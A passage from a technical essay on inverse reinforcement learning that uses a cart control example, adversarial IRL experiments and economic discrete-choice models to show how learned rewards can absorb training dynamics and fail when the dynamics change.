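With the training motor, every c gives the same best control. The shaping terms add up to the final potential minus the initial one, and the final potential is zero for any controller that brings the cart to the mark, so the total is the same for all such controllers. The earlier proof that shaping doesn't change the best control doesn't apply here, because it assumed discounting and a bounded potential, and this problem has neither.

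### A motor three times as strong

If b rises to 3, the old command overshoots, taking the cart from x to x − 3 × 0.618x = −0.854x. The cart swings from one side of the mark to the other, and its distance from the mark shrinks by only about 15% each step.

An agent that plans with the learned cost knows the new motor and solves the problem again. Let sx² be its lowest total learned cost. Minimising the learned cost plus s(x + 3u)² gives u = −Kx, with

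K = (1.618c + 3s)/(1 + 1.618c + 9s).

Write m for the numerator. For sx² to be consistent with itself, the denominator must equal m², so K = 1/m. Replacing 9s by 3m − 4.854c then leaves m² = 3m + 1 − 3.236c. The larger root is the one that brings the cart to the mark, and it gives

K(c) = 2/(3 + √(13 − 12.94c)).

With a gain of K, each step multiplies x by 1 − 3K, so the true total cost starting from x = 1 is (1 + K²)/(1 − (1 − 3K)²).

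| Share absorbed (c) | Gain K | Position after one step from x = 1 | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.303 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.360 | −0.08 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.481 | −0.44 | 1.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.583 | −0.75 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 0.618 | −0.85 | 5.11 |

Half the value function adds about 3% to the cost. The last hundredth adds more than the first ninety-nine together.

This happens because the two parts of the learned cost accumulate over different lengths of time. The best controller for the new motor brings the cart almost to the mark in one step, so it incurs the penalty for departing from the old controller essentially once, for a total of 0.26c. Keeping the old gain avoids that penalty but leaves the cart swinging for many steps, which adds 4.01(1 − c) in true cost. The old gain therefore has a lower learned cost than the best gain only if c is above 0.94. The agent chooses a gain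 between the two. Moving slightly away from the best gain adds little true cost, which is nearly flat around its minimum. The true cost becomes infinite at a gain of ⅔, where the cart swings forever without getting closer to the mark, and the old gain of 0.618 is just below that.

The harm from full absorption also depends on the size and direction of the change. At c = 1, a motor 10% stronger than the old one raises the true cost 0.15% above the minimum, and a motor twice as strong raises it 21% above. Beyond 3.24 times the old strength, the old gain moves the cart farther from the mark at every step. A motor half as strong as the old one raises the true cost only 3% above the minimum, because the old commands are then merely too small.

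### A motor that runs backwards

Suppose instead that someone swaps the motor's wires, so that b = −1. The best control is now u = +0.618x, which again brings the cart 62% of the way to the mark, at a total cost of 1.62 from x = 1. At c = 1, the old command u = −0.618x still has a learned cost of exactly zero at every step, the lowest possible. But it now moves the cart from x to 1.618x at each step, so after ten steps the cart is 123 times as far from the mark as it was at the start.

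For any c below 1, the runaway disappears. The learned cost then contains (1 − c)x², and however small that factor is, a cart that runs away makes the total infinite. The best plan must bring the cart to the mark, and the same calculation as before gives

u = 2x/(1 + √(5 + 12.94c)).

The command has the right sign but is weaker than it should be. As c rises from 0 towards 1, the command falls from 0.618x to 0.382x and the true cost rises from 1.62 to 1.85, which is 15% above the optimum. At c = 1 itself, the cost jumps to infinity.

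An engineer can also rule out the runaway by considering only controllers that bring the cart to the mark. With c = 1, the best of these has the same weakened gain of 0.382. Standard linear-quadratic solvers return the stabilising solution, so an engineer who uses one may never see the runaway. The added requirement is what prevents it, since the learned cost at c = 1 does not penalise the cart for moving away from the mark.

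The infinite horizon also matters, because a runaway cart has little time to accumulate cost over a short one. Many industrial controllers use model predictive control, which plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. With c = 0.99, a controller that plans six steps ahead and adds no cost for the final position sends u = −0.22x, and the cart's distance grows by 22% at every step. If the controller plans seven steps ahead, the distance shrinks by 2% at every step. Under the true cost, planning two steps ahead is enough to halve the distance at every step.

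### The same transformation, used on purpose

Designers of predictive controllers apply potential shaping deliberately. In economic predictive control, the cost of a step is something like an energy bill, which need not be lowest at the point where the system should settle. This makes it hard to prove that the system will settle there. The remedy is to choose a storage function Λ, which assigns a number to each state, and replace the cost ℓ(x,u) by the rotated cost

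ℓ(x,u) + Λ(x) − Λ(x').

With the signs reversed to turn costs into rewards, this is shaping with Φ = Λ, and *A Gauss-Newton-Like Hessian Approximation for Economic NMPC* (2020) states that the optimal plan stays the same. The change is useful for proving stability. In *Convergent Economic Model Predictive Control through parameter-varying storage functions for dissipativity* (2022), for instance, the value function of the rotated problem serves as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest.

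Rotating the cart's cost with Λ = −1.618x² gives 2.618(u + 0.618x)², the fully absorbed cost. This is harmless for an engineer, who still has the original cost and can rotate it again with the new x' when the motor changes. A learner that infers the rotated cost from demonstrations can't do this because it doesn't have the original cost.

### What a controller reveals about its cost

Control theorists studied how to infer an objective from a policy long before the term "inverse reinforcement learning" existed. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) looked for the criteria that lead to a given optimal policy under a system's constraints, and solved some simple cases. A year later, Kalman posed his question about quadratic costs for linear systems with a single control. His main result is a test, based on the feedback loop's frequency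 response, for whether a given control law is optimal for some such cost. Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, extended the question to nonlinear systems and described the answer as all the criteria that make a law optimal "under fixed dynamics", a condition that no longer holds once the cart has a new motor.

The size of this family depends on which costs the learner allows. The absorbed term for the cart contains the product 2xu, called a cross term. Textbook costs have the form qx² + ru², with no cross term, and only those with q = r give a gain of 0.618. A learner that assumes this form therefore recovers the cart's true cost up to scale, which doesn't affect the best control. So only a learner that allows the cross term can infer a misleading cost from the cart.

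When there are more state variables than controls, leaving out the cross term is not enough to make the cost unique. Casti shows that for costs with a fixed control term, the state cost is unique only if there are as many independent controls as state variables. Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, identify the ambiguity that remains in tasks of fixed length, which they call "potential-shaping". They construct it using a quadratic potential whose rate of change does not depend on the control.

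For example, a heavier cart has position y and velocity w, and its motor directly changes only the velocity. The potential y² then changes at the rate 2yw, whatever the motor does at that moment. A learner can add a multiple of 2yw to the running cost and subtract the same multiple of y² from the final cost. This changes the total cost only by a constant that depends on the starting position. This remains true with a stronger motor, because it still acts only on the velocity. It stops being true if the wheels begin to slip and the cart covers half the distance that its measured velocity implies.

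Yu and colleagues rule out this shift between running cost and final cost by assuming that the final cost is a known multiple of the running cost. They also fix the overall scale of the costs. The trajectories then determine both the costs and the dynamics, provided that the expert's gain varies enough over the task and no other change to the costs leaves the behaviour the same. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) also proves that the state cost is unique in a discrete-time problem without a cross term if the number of steps in the horizon exceeds the number of state variables by at least two.

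Other work accepts the ambiguity. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) argues that a wrong state cost is acceptable for predicting an agent's behaviour if it gives the right gain. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) lets the user pick any positive control cost, then looks for a state cost that reproduces the expert's gain. Both approaches are sound as long as the system stays the same. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) goes further and studies when an objective inferred from a predictive controller also predicts actions in states the observer has not seen. A cost that has absorbed the cart's whole value function would predict those actions, since it gives the right command at every x, but it would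 still fail with a new motor.

### Soft-optimal controllers

Cao and colleagues work out the linear-quadratic case for a soft-optimal expert. The state s and action a are single numbers, and the next state is μ̄ + μ_s s + μ_a a plus zero-mean random noise. The reward can be any quadratic in s and a, including a cross term, so it has six coefficients. The expert's policy is then Gaussian, with mean k₁s + k₂ and variance λk₃.

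An observer learns k₁, k₂ and k₃, which leaves three of the six coefficients free. They correspond to the three coefficients of a quadratic value function, β₂s² + β₁s + β₀, in line with the general theorem that the value function is arbitrary. Changing β₀ only adds a constant to the reward. The most important is β₂. If the size of the noise doesn't depend on s or a, the coefficients of s², sa and a² in the reward must be

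(−k₁²/2k₃, k₁/k₃, −1/2k₃) − β₂(γμ_s² − 1, 2γμ_sμ_a, γμ_a²).

The first bracket is the penalty −(a − k₁s)²/2k₃ for departing from the expert's average action. For the cart, with γ taken to 1, this penalty is −2.618(u + 0.618x)², and the second bracket is (0, 2, 1), meaning 2xu + u². Changing β₂ from 0 to −1.618 turns the fully absorbed reward into the true one. The factor of 2.618 comes from the randomness in the expert's actions. We could recover only the 0.618 from a strictly optimal controller, so the reward's scale would also be undetermined.

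As in the earlier examples, the tie-breaker determines where on this line a learner ends up. A method that treats the expert as caring only about the current step gives β₂ = 0, which is full absorption. Minimizing the sum of squares of the three cost coefficients gives c = −0.12, a slight absorption in the opposite direction. When the motor is three times as strong, the resulting controller's cost is only 0.1% higher than the best controller's. The same rule gave c = 0.55 in the three-state example and failed there. It works well here because the true cost has no cross term and absorbing a potential adds one.

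A quadratic reward that depends only on the state cannot explain the cart's controller. Cao and colleagues prove that such a reward can explain a Gaussian policy only for one value of k₁. When the noise has a constant size, this value is −μ_s/μ_a, which for the cart means a gain of 1. If the reward doesn't penalize commands, the best controller moves the cart to the mark in one step, so a gain of 0.618 is evidence that the reward does penalize them.

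Cao and colleagues show that the policies of two experts together determine the quadratic reward up to a constant if the experts have the same reward and dynamics but different discount factors. The observer must also know both discount factors. Each expert's policy is consistent with a line of possible rewards, and the line's direction depends on the discount factor γ. For the cart's dynamics, the direction is (0, 2, 1) as γ approaches 1 and (−0.5, 1, 0.5) at γ = 0.5. These lines are not parallel, so they can meet in only one point. In a numerical test with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues fitted a reward to the policy of one expert with γ = 0.95. The fitted reward reproduced the policy but did not match the true reward. Adding the policy for γ = 0.25 reduced the errors in the reward by an order of magnitude.

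Observing the expert with two different motors also identifies the quadratic part, since the direction for b = 3 is (0, 6, 9). With the stronger motor, the expert's gain would be 0.303, which only c = 0 can produce. Without discounting, changing the motor cannot reveal a linear potential, β₁x. This potential adds a multiple of u to the reward, and with any motor the commands that bring the cart from x to the mark sum to −x/b, so the addition cannot affect the choice of controller. The published condition for identifying the linear part contains γμ_s + 1 where the derivation requires γμ_s − 1. With the printed sign, the condition would wrongly count this case as identifiable.

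### Robots on four floors

The experiment closest to the cart's change of motor, which used real wheels, is in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026). Ren and Kamgarpour study several agents that share a linear system, each with its own quadratic cost. They infer the costs from the agents' policies, use the inferred costs to plan under new dynamics, and compare the result with planning from the true costs. They prove that for small changes in the dynamics, the gap in true cost between the two plans grows at most in proportion to the size of the change and the error in the inferred costs. The constant in their bound grows exponentially with the square of the number of steps, so the bound is of little use for long tasks.

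They then computed policies for three small wheeled robots on a laboratory floor, inferred the costs from these policies and used those costs to control the robots on other surfaces. In their model, a new surface changes only how strongly each wheel responds to its command, which is the role of b for the cart. The table gives the size of this change and the average gap in cost over ten runs. The last column is the increase in the gap from its value of 0.77 on the original floor, divided by the size of the change.

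| Surface | Gap in cost | Change in the dynamics | Added gap per unit of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory floor | 0.77 | 0 | – |
| Paper | 2.46 | 0.195 | 8.7 |
| Fabric | 6.13 | 0.618 | 8.7 |
| Wet floor | 42.25 | 2.81 | 14.8 |

On paper and fabric, the gap grows in proportion to the change. On the wet floor, it grows faster.

These numbers fit the theorem but do not measure absorption alone. The gap is between the robots' actual runs and the runs the model predicts under the true costs, so it also includes any model error, as the 0.77 on the original floor indicates. On the wet floor, the wheels slipped and the robots did not move, but a controller with the true costs might have been stuck there too. Separating absorption from model error would require running the robots on each surface with both the true and the inferred costs.

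## Experiments with learned rewards in simulated agents

In simulation, we can compare an agent trained on the learned reward in the changed environment with one trained there on the true reward, a comparison that was missing for the wheeled robots. Fu and colleagues ran such tests in 2017 with their own algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), and several later experiments reuse their tasks. We could calculate how much of the dynamics the cart's reward absorbed, but most of the learned rewards here are neural networks, so we have to infer it from which agents fail and where.

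### How the algorithm works

AIRL alternates between improving a policy and improving a classifier, called the discriminator, that separates the policy's behaviour from the expert's. Given a state and an action, the discriminator outputs the probability that they came from the expert:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the current policy's own probability of taking the action. The algorithm knows this number, so it only has to learn the score f. Each round has three steps:

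1. The policy acts in the training environment, and the algorithm records the states and actions.
2. The algorithm adjusts f so that D is higher on the expert's records and lower on the policy's.
3. The algorithm improves the policy with the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

On average, the −log π part of this reward equals the policy's entropy, so the policy moves towards the soft-optimal policy for f with λ = 1.

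The plant owner, for example, leaves a healthy plant unwatered on 38% of summer days. If the current policy does so on 50%, the best possible discriminator gives a skipped day a 43% chance of coming from the owner and a watered day a 56% chance. The policy receives a reward of −0.29 for skipping and +0.22 for watering, so it begins to water more often. Once it skips 38% of days, both rewards are zero.

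At that point D is ½ for every state and action, which requires exp f(s,a) = π(a|s). The score has therefore converged to log π, the reward that makes an agent copy the old policy under any dynamics. An older method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a discriminator without π in its formula. This discriminator also ends at ½ everywhere, but it then no longer distinguishes between actions, so Fu and colleagues consider it unsuitable as a reward.

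### Separating the reward from the shaping

To obtain a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues split the score into a reward g and a shaping term with potential h:

f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s).

After training, they keep g and discard h. Whether this helps depends on what g may depend on. In a deterministic environment the converged score still has to equal log π(a|s), so

g(s,a) = log π(a|s) + h(s) − γh(s').

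This is the formula from Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, with h as the arbitrary function v, so every h fits if g can depend on the action. If g can depend only on the state, the right-hand side must be the same for every action. Under certain conditions, this restricts h enough that g matches the true reward up to a constant.

We can calculate the difference for the three-state example. Suppose that g and h have one adjustable number per entry, that all of them start at zero, and that training converges. As with the ordinary fit, gradient updates then lead to the smallest numbers that reproduce the expert. Apart from amounts that are the same on both routes, a share c gives

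g(S,a) = γc, g(A) = 1 − c and h(A) = 1 − c,

with the negatives for b and B. Half the sum of squares is γ²c² + 2(1 − c)², which is smallest at c = 2/(2 + γ²). The table uses γ = 0.9.

| What the agent uses as its reward | Share absorbed (c) | How often a soft-optimal agent chooses a after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The whole score f(s,a), without a split | 1 | 86% |
| g(s,a), after discarding h | 0.71 | 68% |
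| g(s), after discarding h | 0 | 14% |

Adding the shaping term lowers the share from 1 to 0.71, still above the threshold of ½. The smallest solution relies mainly on g(S,a) because explaining the expert's behavior this way takes one number per route, whereas using the value of the next state takes two, g(A) and h(A).

Random transitions cause a different problem, even for a state-only g. The traveller's shortcut, for example, led to the harbour nine times in ten and otherwise to the bog. The expert chooses the shortcut before knowing the outcome, so the converged score for that step is log π wherever the traveller ends up. But g(start) + h(s') − h(start) is the same for both outcomes only if h(harbour) = h(bog). Each of these places has only one action, so the score for leaving is log 1 = 0, which makes g(harbour) and g(bog) equal as well. Any exact fit therefore gives the bog the same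 reward as the harbour, 3 more than the inn. An agent with this reward takes the shortcut even if it always leads to the bog.

Fu and colleagues' proof that the reward can be recovered applies only to deterministic environments. For stochastic environments, they describe f(s,a,s') as an estimate of the advantage from a single sampled next state, s'. This estimate varies with s', whereas a perfect discriminator's score does not.

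### Three tests with changed dynamics

The first test used small problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The agent started in state 1 and earned a reward of 1 whenever it acted in state 0. Fu and colleagues drew the transition probabilities at random, learned a reward, and then used it to plan with new transition probabilities. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward, although this was not guaranteed for random transitions, and the new agent performed optimally. With a state-action g, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage function, and the new agent did only slightly better than one acting at random.

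A result like this is expected if the learned reward has fully absorbed the training dynamics. An agent that maximises the advantage repeats its old choices, and once the transitions have been redrawn, those choices are unrelated to where the reward is. In the gridworld, by contrast, the old policy still led part of the way to the goal.

In the second test, a point moved through a two-dimensional maze to a goal. It had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right at test time. In the third test, the expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs for the test. In both tests, they trained a new agent on each learned reward and scored the agent by the true reward. The table gives their averages over five runs. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that scores whole trajectories instead of single steps.

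| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| New agent trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy, copied unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |

Training on the state-only AIRL reward closed 98% of the performance gap between the copied policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the maze, and about half of it on the ant. The damaged ant trained on this reward learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its two hind legs, whereas the intact ant had run sideways.

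The two AIRL rows differ only in whether the reward can depend on the action, so the large gap in their scores is good evidence that the action input lowered the scores. The agents trained on state-action rewards also scored close to the copied policy, as they would if the reward had absorbed the training dynamics. Fu and colleagues report that in the maze these rewards encouraged agents to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked.

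In the maze and ant experiments, however, the state-action reward cannot have been exactly log π. According to the appendix, g was linear and the policies were Gaussian in both tasks. A linear g can reward pushing in one direction, but it cannot represent the square of the action, which appears in the log-probability of a Gaussian policy. The 16-state problems are a cleaner test of full absorption because g was a table with a separate adjustable number for each entry.

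Action dependence cannot explain the state-only ant's shortfall, because its reward had no action input. Part of the shortfall may have existed before the change. In a separate imitation test on an intact ant, the policy trained alongside a state-only AIRL reward reached a return of 1,089, compared with the expert's 1,538. A crawling ant also passes through positions that the running expert never demonstrated, where the learned reward is an extrapolation.

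### Discriminators that forget

GAN-GCL failed both transfer tests even with a state-only reward, so failing a transfer test does not prove that the reward absorbed the dynamics. GAN-GCL also did badly in the imitation tests, where the dynamics stayed the same. Its policy scored 461 on the ant and −671 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, while state-action AIRL scored 1,239 and 1,840. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator trained on whole trajectories, like GAN-GCL's, overfits easily.

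Learned rewards can mislead a new agent for another reason, which affects AIRL too. In each round of training, the discriminator only has to separate the expert from the current policy. By the end, that policy is nearly as good as the expert, and the discriminator may no longer correctly score the clumsy movements a new agent starts with. To counter this, Fu and colleagues trained each discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

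Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, measured the forgetting directly. They trained GAIL on HalfCheetah and saved the discriminator every five rounds. They also trained an agent on the true reward, saved its behaviour at every stage from beginner to expert, and scored all of it with each saved discriminator. Early discriminators correctly classified poor running as not the expert's. The final ones did not, and they gave poor running a higher reward than good running. The dynamics never changed, so the reward's absorption of the dynamics could not have caused this error.

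Training a new agent on the learned reward under the old dynamics helps to separate the two causes. The agent still learns well if the reward has only absorbed a potential, which causes failure only under new dynamics, but it can fail if the reward no longer scores unskilled agents correctly.

In *f-IRL* (2020), Tianwei Ni and colleagues ran this kind of check on AIRL with a state-only reward. On HalfCheetah, the policy trained alongside the reward reached 19% of the expert's return, and a new agent trained on the finished reward reached −3%. They did not run the check on their other three tasks because AIRL had already failed to imitate the expert there. New agents trained on state-only rewards from an older maximum-entropy method reached 79% to 96% of the expert's return across the four tasks.

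*f-IRL* also gives a theoretical reason for AIRL's difficulties. Fu and colleagues justified the algorithm by matching its updates to those of maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. Ni and colleagues show that the updates match only once the policy and the discriminator are both optimal. Until then, AIRL's updates may be biased.

### Repeating the maze and the ant

Ni and colleagues propose a method that learns a state-only reward without using the expert's actions. It compares how often the expert and a soft-optimal agent visit each state, raises the reward along paths through states that the expert visits more, retrains the agent and repeats. They tested it on the disabled ant, using 16 demonstrations and code from Fu and colleagues. The new agent's return was 141.1, compared with 145.5 for the older maximum-entropy method.

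They also ran AIRL on this task but could not match the published result, so the 130.3 in their comparison comes from the 2017 paper. Their score of −29.9 for the copied GAIL policy appears to have been taken from the wrong task, since Fu and colleagues report −29.9 for the maze and −58.8 for the ant. Using −58.8 slightly widens the gap between copying a policy and learning a reward.

The true reward's score of 315.5 is also a low standard. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) trained agents on the true reward in the same environment with soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the reward, and their average return was 1,089. Ni and colleagues also used SAC to train on their learned reward, so their 141.1 is about 13% of the return SAC achieved on the true reward, although training lengths may have differed. In the maze,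 by contrast, SAC on the true reward reached −7.33, not far above the −8.82 of the original state-only AIRL reward.

Arnob then rebuilt AIRL around SAC, with a state-only reward, and retrained the policies on the changed tasks. The agents reached the goal in the maze, but their results varied widely between runs. Starting each attempt from a random point on an expert's path improved the average and reduced the spread. The method failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the leg lengths Fu and colleagues chose may have made their task easier to relearn, and thinks that tests with other body shapes would be needed to settle the question.

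Arnob notes that the ant's disabled joints have a gear ratio of 1, while the others have 150, so the same command produces 1/150 of the torque in the disabled joints. Like the cart's new motor, this changes what a command does, but only in two of the four legs.

The later paper *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to SAC itself as a cause of poor transfer. Yangchun Zhang and Yirui Zhou compared AIRL using SAC with AIRL using PPO, which they treat as maximising reward alone. With SAC, AIRL imitated the expert faster and better in two mazes and on the ant, but the rewards it learned transferred very poorly. They recommend learning the reward with PPO and then training the new agent with SAC.

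To explain the result, they prove that a state-only reward learned with SAC contains, besides expected shaping, the term

γαE_T[log π(a'|s')],

where α is the weight of the entropy bonus and a' is the expert's next action. This term depends on the old policy and on the training dynamics. It appears because the theorem combines an expert who maximises reward alone with a learner that assumes an entropy bonus. In their imitation tests, however, the experts were SAC agents, which do receive the bonus, so the theorem does not describe those tests exactly.

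A simpler reason may be that the entropy bonus is counted twice, since AIRL's training reward, f − log π, already includes one and SAC adds another. When the policy matches the expert, f − log π is zero for every action, so SAC's bonus pushes the policy towards randomness. Arnob found that training the policy on g alone, which counts the bonus only once, gave much better imitation on the ant, but transfer to the disabled ant still failed.

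These retests cast more doubt on the ant result than on the maze result. Arnob and *f-IRL* both replaced the original policy algorithm with SAC, so their failures with AIRL do not show that the 2017 number was wrong, only that a state-only reward is not enough for transfer when the rest of the training goes badly.

### Hiding the next state from the reward

Luo and colleagues tried to keep the reward from absorbing the dynamics while still letting it depend on the action. To reproduce the absorbed term, a network must in effect predict the next state from the current state and action. Their method, DARL, removes the information needed for this prediction from the discriminator's input.

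Two small neural networks, called encoders, separately turn the state and the action into lists of numbers. The discriminator receives only the combined list, z. Another network learns to predict the next state, s', from z, while the encoders learn to produce a z from which the prediction fits the actual next state no better than it fits one picked at random from the data. This lowers an estimated upper bound on the mutual information between z and s', which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. Luo and colleagues keep the encoders separate because a single encoder could compute the next state internally.

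To counter forgetting, DARL saves the discriminator every five rounds and averages the rewards from all the saved copies. Over 500 rounds this gives about 100 discriminators, including some from early in training, when the policy still performed poorly.

An encoder that hid everything about the next state would also have to hide information the reward needs, because in a simulation with short time steps the next state is almost the same as the current one. A runner's current speed, for example, closely predicts its speed a moment later, so the encoder would have to hide it, even though a reward for running depends on it. The weight η sets the compromise between hiding the next state and recognising the expert. Luo and colleagues found the results sensitive to η, and their chosen values range from 0.0003 for two of the tasks to 1 for the ant. Choosing η would be difficult without access to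 the true reward.

The experiments tested DARL on four simulated bodies by changing gravity. Each new environment had a set of 20 gravity values drawn between 5.3 and 18 m/s² (Earth's is 9.8), and each attempt used one of them at random. A new agent trained in each environment on the learned reward. The experiments also measured reward consistency, the fraction of training updates in which the agent's learned return and its true return moved in the same direction. A reward unrelated to the true one would score about 0.5.

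| Reward | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, trained on all earlier behaviour | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

State-only AIRL was more consistent than state-action AIRL in three of the four tasks, as the absorption account predicts, but its scores were low. In HalfCheetah it did worse than the state-action version. Fu and colleagues' state-only policy also fell furthest behind in HalfCheetah, with a return of 892 against 1,840 for the state-action policy. A state-only reward cannot penalize effort. This is probably not the main reason for the two results, because new agents trained on the state-only rewards from *f-IRL* slightly exceeded the expert's return in the same task.

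The last row is a version of GAIL that trains its discriminator on all of the policy's past behaviour. It addresses forgetting but not absorption, yet it scored higher than state-only AIRL in every task (the differences on Ant and HalfCheetah are within the margin of error). Forgetting therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as absorption for these baselines. The comparison also favours DARL, because Luo and colleagues took each baseline's reward from its final discriminator alone, the one most likely to be affected by forgetting.

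The returns support this reading. Under the changed gravity, agents trained on GAIL's reward did worse than the old policy did without retraining. A reward whose only fault was having absorbed exactly the expert's value function would have led them back to the old policy and to about the same return. Agents trained on DARL's reward did at least as well as the old policy, and nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

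Luo and colleagues also switched off the hiding (η = 0) but kept the averaging over old discriminators. Comparing this ablation's HalfCheetah results under the old and new gravity helps to separate absorption from forgetting.

| Reward in HalfCheetah | New agent, old gravity | New agent, changed gravity |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, with neither remedy | Falls short of the expert | Falls short of the copied policy |
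| DARL without hiding | Learns the task | Learns nothing |
| DARL | Reaches the expert's level | Close to an agent with the true reward |

A reward that had absorbed the dynamics but retained what it learned early in training would produce the results in the middle row. These results do not prove absorption, since a network may also give arbitrary scores to movements that occur only under the new gravity. But forgetting alone does not explain why the same reward worked before the change and stopped working after it.

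When Luo and colleagues changed joint damping along with gravity, DARL still worked well on three of the bodies, but on the ant the new agent did much worse than the copied policy. They suggest that the ant's many joints make it hard for the encoders to remove the dynamics and keep the rest. Under the old gravity, the hopper's reward worked better when the dynamics weren't hidden from it.

### Combining experience from several environments

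More recent work gives the learner demonstrations from several environments. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) considers cases in which both the dynamics and the goal vary. For example, the demonstrations might show an expert running fast on a normal surface and slowly on a slippery one. The learner must then infer a reward for running fast on the slippery surface, a combination that the demonstrations don't include.

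ConTraIRL trains two encoders. The dynamics encoder learns to give similar outputs for expert states from the same dynamics, whatever the goal, and the goal encoder learns to give similar outputs for expert states with the same goal, whatever the dynamics. Both compare only states from the same phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running, and the environment supplies labels for the phase, the dynamics and the goal. An agent's reward for a state is the sum of the state's similarity to expert states from the same dynamics and its similarity to expert states with the same goal.

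The reward takes the dynamics label as an input, and part of it rewards moving as experts move under those dynamics, so it lacks the independence from the dynamics that Fu and colleagues wanted. Using the label avoids carrying the old dynamics into the new environment, but only if the learner has already been trained on expert behavior under the new dynamics. The reward also does not depend on actions, so it cannot favor an action for the state it led to under the old dynamics.

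Gui and colleagues tested ConTraIRL, which uses two encoders, on four simulated bodies with unseen combinations of dynamics and goals. The new agents reached 93% to 97% of the expert's return, compared with 50% to 57% for TraIRL, an earlier method with one shared encoder. When the goal stayed fixed and only the dynamics varied, both methods reached 96% to 98%, so the advantage of two encoders came from the new combinations. In simulated assistive tasks, such as feeding a person around obstacles, ConTraIRL succeeded in 62% of attempts, twice as often as the next-best method.

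These results are not directly comparable with those for the maze and the ant, because ConTraIRL also trained in the target environment while learning the reward and received 20% of the states from one expert demonstration there. The next table shows how the share of the expert's return in HalfCheetah changed as Gui and colleagues provided fewer of these states.

| Expert states from the new environment | 20% | 10% | 5% | None |
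|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| TraIRL | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Fu and colleagues gave their learner no demonstrations from the changed environment, as in the last column. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without any demonstrated states from that environment is outside the scope of their work, and none of the four methods they compared exceeded 6% of the expert's return in that setting.

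## A firm's decision to close: the same problem in economics

Economists often have to predict how people will respond to a policy that nobody has tried, much like a learner with no demonstrations from the changed environment. Many use dynamic discrete choice, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that developed separately. They infer payoffs, their word for rewards, from past decisions, then change the conditions and solve for the new best behaviour. To choose among the payoffs that fit those decisions, they often set one action's payoff to zero, the same convention that made the plant owner's learned reward absorb a potential.

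### Inferring payoffs from decisions

In a 1987 study, John Rust modelled the replacement of bus engines. The state is the mileage, and the actions are to keep the engine or replace it. An economist who observes the mileage and the decisions can try to infer the costs of running and replacing an engine.

A decision-maker may treat two engines with the same mileage differently. To account for this, the model adds to each action's payoff a random shock that the decision-maker sees but the economist doesn't. Economists usually assume the shocks follow a bell-like distribution called type I extreme value. If the shocks average zero, the resulting decisions are exactly those of a soft-optimal expert, with λ set by the size of the shocks, so the earlier results for such experts apply here too.

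Economists knew long before Cao and colleagues that decisions leave one payoff per state undetermined. Rust showed in 1994 that decisions alone do not determine the payoffs, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out what else an economist has to assume. In their two-period model, the economist must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and both the present payoff and the future value of one reference action. The choice probabilities then determine the payoffs of all the other actions.

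Magnac and Thesmar also cite Charles Manski's proof that for any model of people who look ahead, some model of people who care only about the present predicts the same choices. The payoffs in the second model are the λ log π of the earlier sections, which make an agent repeat its old policy under any dynamics.

### What setting a payoff to zero absorbs

Suppose that the reference action J truly pays r(s,J), but the economist sets its payoff to zero in every state. The fitted payoffs still have to explain the decisions, so they can differ from the true ones only by an absorbed term. That term must cancel r(s,J):

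r(s,J) + γE_T[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) = 0, where s' is the state that follows J.

Rearranging this equation gives Φ(s) = r(s,J) + γE_T[Φ(s')], so the potential Φ(s) is the value of taking the reference action J now and at every later step under the observed dynamics. The fitted payoff of every other action a then includes the absorbed term for this potential.

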